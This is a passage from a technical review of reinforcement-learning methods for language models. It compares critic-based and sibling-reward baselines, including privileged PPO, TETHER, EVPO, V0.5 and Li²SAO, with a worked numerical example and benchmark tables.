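| DAPO | No critic | 46.2% | 49.3% |
| PPO | Nothing | 43.5% | 47.9% |
| Privileged PPO | Correct answer only | 45.6% | 48.5% |
| Privileged PPO | Siblings with the same outcome | 43.6% | 48.6% |
| Privileged PPO | Right and wrong siblings, unlabelled | 44.1% | 48.8% |
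| Privileged PPO | Right and wrong siblings, labelled | 50.3% | 51.6% |

Most of the gain disappeared without the labels or without the contrast between right and wrong. The correct answer alone added at most about two points to PPO, in line with Wei and colleagues' finding that a critic with the reference solution barely improved the policy. The answer to a mathematics problem is often a single number, which is little help in judging whether a half-finished argument is on track, whereas a solved Sudoku grid can be used to check each move.

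Siblings also made small critics more useful. With a 0.6-billion-parameter critic that received siblings as input, the smaller policy reached 47.8%, higher than every method in the table that lacked labelled siblings of both kinds.

Liang and colleagues checked the critics against averages over 256 continuations. Near the end of a response, the mean squared error was about 0.05 with siblings and 0.15 without. But the predicted changes from one reasoning step to the next correlated only weakly with the measured changes, at about 0.2 with siblings and almost zero without. The siblings mainly helped the critic recognise which responses would succeed, and it still judged single steps poorly.

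### TETHER: a weighted average of the two baselines

The second method in *Le Critique*, TETHER, leaves the critic's input alone and mixes its prediction with the leave-one-out baseline. Each update has four steps:

1. For each response $i$, compute the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$ and the critic's prediction $V_{i,t}$ at every token.
2. Use $(1-\rho)\,b_i+\rho\,V_{i,t}$ as the baseline. The weight $\rho$ comes from earlier batches and starts at 0, which gives plain leave-one-out.
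3. Once the advantages are fixed, find the weight $\hat\rho$ that would have predicted this batch's rewards with the smallest squared error.
4. Replace $\rho$ with $0.95\rho+0.05\hat\rho$ and use the result for the next batch.

The least-squares weight has a simple formula, in which the sums run over all tokens in the batch and the result is limited to the range from 0 to 1:

$$\hat\rho=\frac{\sum (R_i-b_i)(V_{i,t}-b_i)}{\sum (V_{i,t}-b_i)^2}.$$

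Take a batch with one group of five responses, each a single token long:

| Responses | Reward $R$ | Leave-one-out $b$ | Critic $V$ | $R-b$ | $V-b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The products in the numerator add up to 0.25 and the squares in the denominator to 0.75, so $\hat\rho=1/3$. The total squared error is 1.25 for leave-one-out, 1.5 for the critic and 1.17 for the mixture. The critic is the worse predictor overall, but it gets a third of the weight because it is closer on response 5. If this is the first batch, the weight for the next one is 0.017. If every later batch also gave 1/3, $\rho$ would need 14 updates to get halfway to 1/3.

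The weight must come from earlier batches, because fitting it to the current batch would make a response's baseline depend on its own reward, which biases the gradient. With the same numbers, applying the fitted weight of 1/3 to this batch would give response 5 a baseline of 0.83. If response 5 had been right, all five leave-one-out baselines would equal the rewards, the fitted weight would be 0, and the baseline for response 5 would be 1.

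Mixing the two baselines can improve the advantage estimate at the start of a response only a little. With groups of four and a success rate of 50%, the leave-one-out baseline has an error variance of 0.083. If the critic is equally inaccurate and its errors are independent, the best mixture halves this to 0.042. The average squared advantage falls only from 0.33 to 0.29, because most of it comes from variation in the reward itself. A larger gain requires a critic whose estimates reflect changes in value later in the response.

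TETHER beat the ordinary critic on Reasoning Gym (with groups of eight), CodeIO, Sudoku and MiniF2F. Compared with the group mean, it did better on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, tied on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku. For MiniF2F, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model tried to prove theorems in Lean, with up to three attempts, groups of four and three seeds. Like the other critic runs, TETHER used two extra machines.

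Surprisingly, TETHER lost on Sudoku even though it can always fall back on the sibling rewards. Instead, it gave the critic more weight on Sudoku than on any other task. *Le Critique* suggests that a poor critic early in training slows later progress. That may explain why the critic alone did badly, but TETHER lost despite starting from the leave-one-out baseline.

A more likely cause is that TETHER uses one weight for all positions. The outcome is easy to predict when a grid is nearly full, and tokens from that stage may raise the critic's weight on early moves too, where the sibling rewards could be the better baseline. The paper proposes a separate weight for each stretch of the response but does not test it. The least-squares fit also does not account for the size of each token's score, so the mixture that best predicts rewards may not give the least noisy gradient.

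### A hard switch and a frozen value model

For each group, *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses only the critic as the baseline if the critic's explained variance is positive, and only the group mean otherwise. In the example with five responses, the explained variance is −0.31, so EVPO would ignore the critic. The gradient is biased because the choice of baseline depends on the same rewards from which the baseline is then subtracted.

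Pan and colleagues prove that, when the variances are known exactly, the switch gives advantages with no more variance than the better of the two baselines. But a constant error in the critic's predictions doesn't affect explained variance. A critic whose predictions are all far too high can still have positive explained variance if its predictions are slightly higher for successful responses. EVPO would then use the critic despite the noise that the offset adds. TETHER's squared-error fit penalizes such an offset.

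EVPO did better than PPO and GRPO on all four tasks tested. It solved 60.4% of Sokoban puzzles, compared with 31.4% for PPO and 15.6% for GRPO, and 41.6% of mathematics problems, compared with 37.3% for PPO and 37.9% for GRPO. These figures are each run's best validation result on only 32 prompts, so the lead in mathematics is uncertain.

A critic can also stay frozen during training. *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a pretrained model that predicts the policy's success rate on a new prompt from its recent results on other prompts. The baseline equals this prediction unless the group's results clearly contradict it. If the prediction is 50% and the group has four responses, three successes leave the baseline at 50%, while four raise it to 87.5%.

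Groups of four or eight outperformed GRPO with groups of 16 at the same total number of responses, though only GRPO used a KL penalty. Training failed to converge with groups of one or two. Zhang and colleagues fit the weight on the same responses they train on and accept the resulting bias. Training the value model took about 40 hours on 128 GPUs.

### A λ just below 1

*Le Critique* tested λ = 0.999888, the setting mentioned in the section on critics, in a separate experiment on Reasoning Gym. That setting gave clearly higher rewards than λ = 1 with both the ordinary and the privileged critic. The value equals $0.4^{1/8192}$, so the final reward keeps a weight of 40% at the first token of an 8,192-token response. At λ = 0.999, that weight would be 0.03%.

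When a coarse search over a few values finds λ = 1 best, the lower values may just have been far too low for the length of the responses, and the critic may still help at a λ between those values and 1. This applies to several of the near-ties between PPO and group baselines.

The evidence for a gain is still thin, since it comes from one task and two seeds. Under VAPO's length-adaptive rule, the new value corresponds to an α of about 1.1 for a full-length response. Wei and colleagues found almost no difference between α = 1.5 and λ = 1 on their control tasks, so the best setting probably depends on the task and the critic.

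### Li²SAO: siblings first, then a critic

Training can also use sibling rewards and a critic at different times. SAO, the asynchronous method with one response per prompt, relies on extensive value pretraining. In *Li2SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) first reproduced SAO without that pretraining and called this version LiSAO. When policy updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on mathematics with a Python tool, which means the variance of its errors was about four and six times that of the rewards. Explained variance didn't reach zero until about step 30 on mathematics and step 36 with the tool.

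Their method, Li²SAO, avoids using this untrained critic. It starts with 16 prompts and eight responses to each, and trains the policy with GRPO's advantages, including the division by the standard deviation. Meanwhile, the critic learns to predict each reward minus the group mean, so it can't reduce its loss just by recognising easy prompts. The critic trains only on groups with both right and wrong responses and, where possible, only on tokens after a response diverges from the siblings with the other outcome. A *ranking loss* also pushes its final prediction higher for right responses than for wrong ones.

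The method switches permanently to 128 prompts with one response each once the critic passes two tests for ten steps in a row. The critic's explained variance within groups must exceed 0.2, and it must rank more than 65% of right–wrong pairs correctly. The switch happened at steps 142 and 137 on the two tasks. From then on, the policy uses the critic's advantages with α = 1.5, and the critic learns to predict the full reward. It has to relearn how hard each prompt is, because the earlier targets left that out.

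Bai and colleagues trained four-billion-parameter models and averaged single-attempt accuracy over the AIME competitions of 2024 to 2026:

| Method | Mathematics, step 100 | Mathematics, step 500 | With Python, step 100 | With Python, step 500 | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1% | 63.6% | 51.4% | 61.8% | 36.4 and 39.6 |
| LiSAO | 25.2% | 61.9% | 45.4% | 63.2% | 31.8 and 35.5 |
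| Li²SAO | 42.5% | 67.0% | 52.2% | 64.6% | 28.9 and 33.1 |

All methods used eight GPUs, and the GRPO hours are from the faster of its two hardware arrangements. This comparison therefore includes the critic's computation, unlike the one in *Le Critique*. Li²SAO still finished first because it does not require waiting for whole groups.

The accuracy gains are harder to attribute to the critic. Li²SAO already led GRPO by 7.4 points on mathematics at step 100, before the critic affected the policy. Both methods were using the same kind of advantage at that point, so the lead must come from SAO's rule for out-of-date tokens, which the GRPO runs lacked, or from chance. The paper has no run that uses both GRPO's advantages and this rule throughout training.

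The ablations suggest large variation between runs. Without the ranking loss, accuracy on mathematics at step 500 averaged 62.7%, below GRPO, even though that loss is used only until the switch. Training the critic on full rewards from the start lowered accuracy on the 2025 AIME at step 100 from 39.0% to 29.4%, but the critic could not have caused this drop unless that run switched much earlier.

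Bai and colleagues also trained two 30-billion-parameter models to repair software. On SWE-bench Verified, the general model solved 27.2% of tasks with Li²SAO, 25.4% with LiSAO and 24.6% with GRPO. The model specialised in code solved 54.2%, 53.2% and 52.8%, respectively. The three methods rank in the same order for both models, but with 500 tasks each figure has a standard error of about two percentage points.
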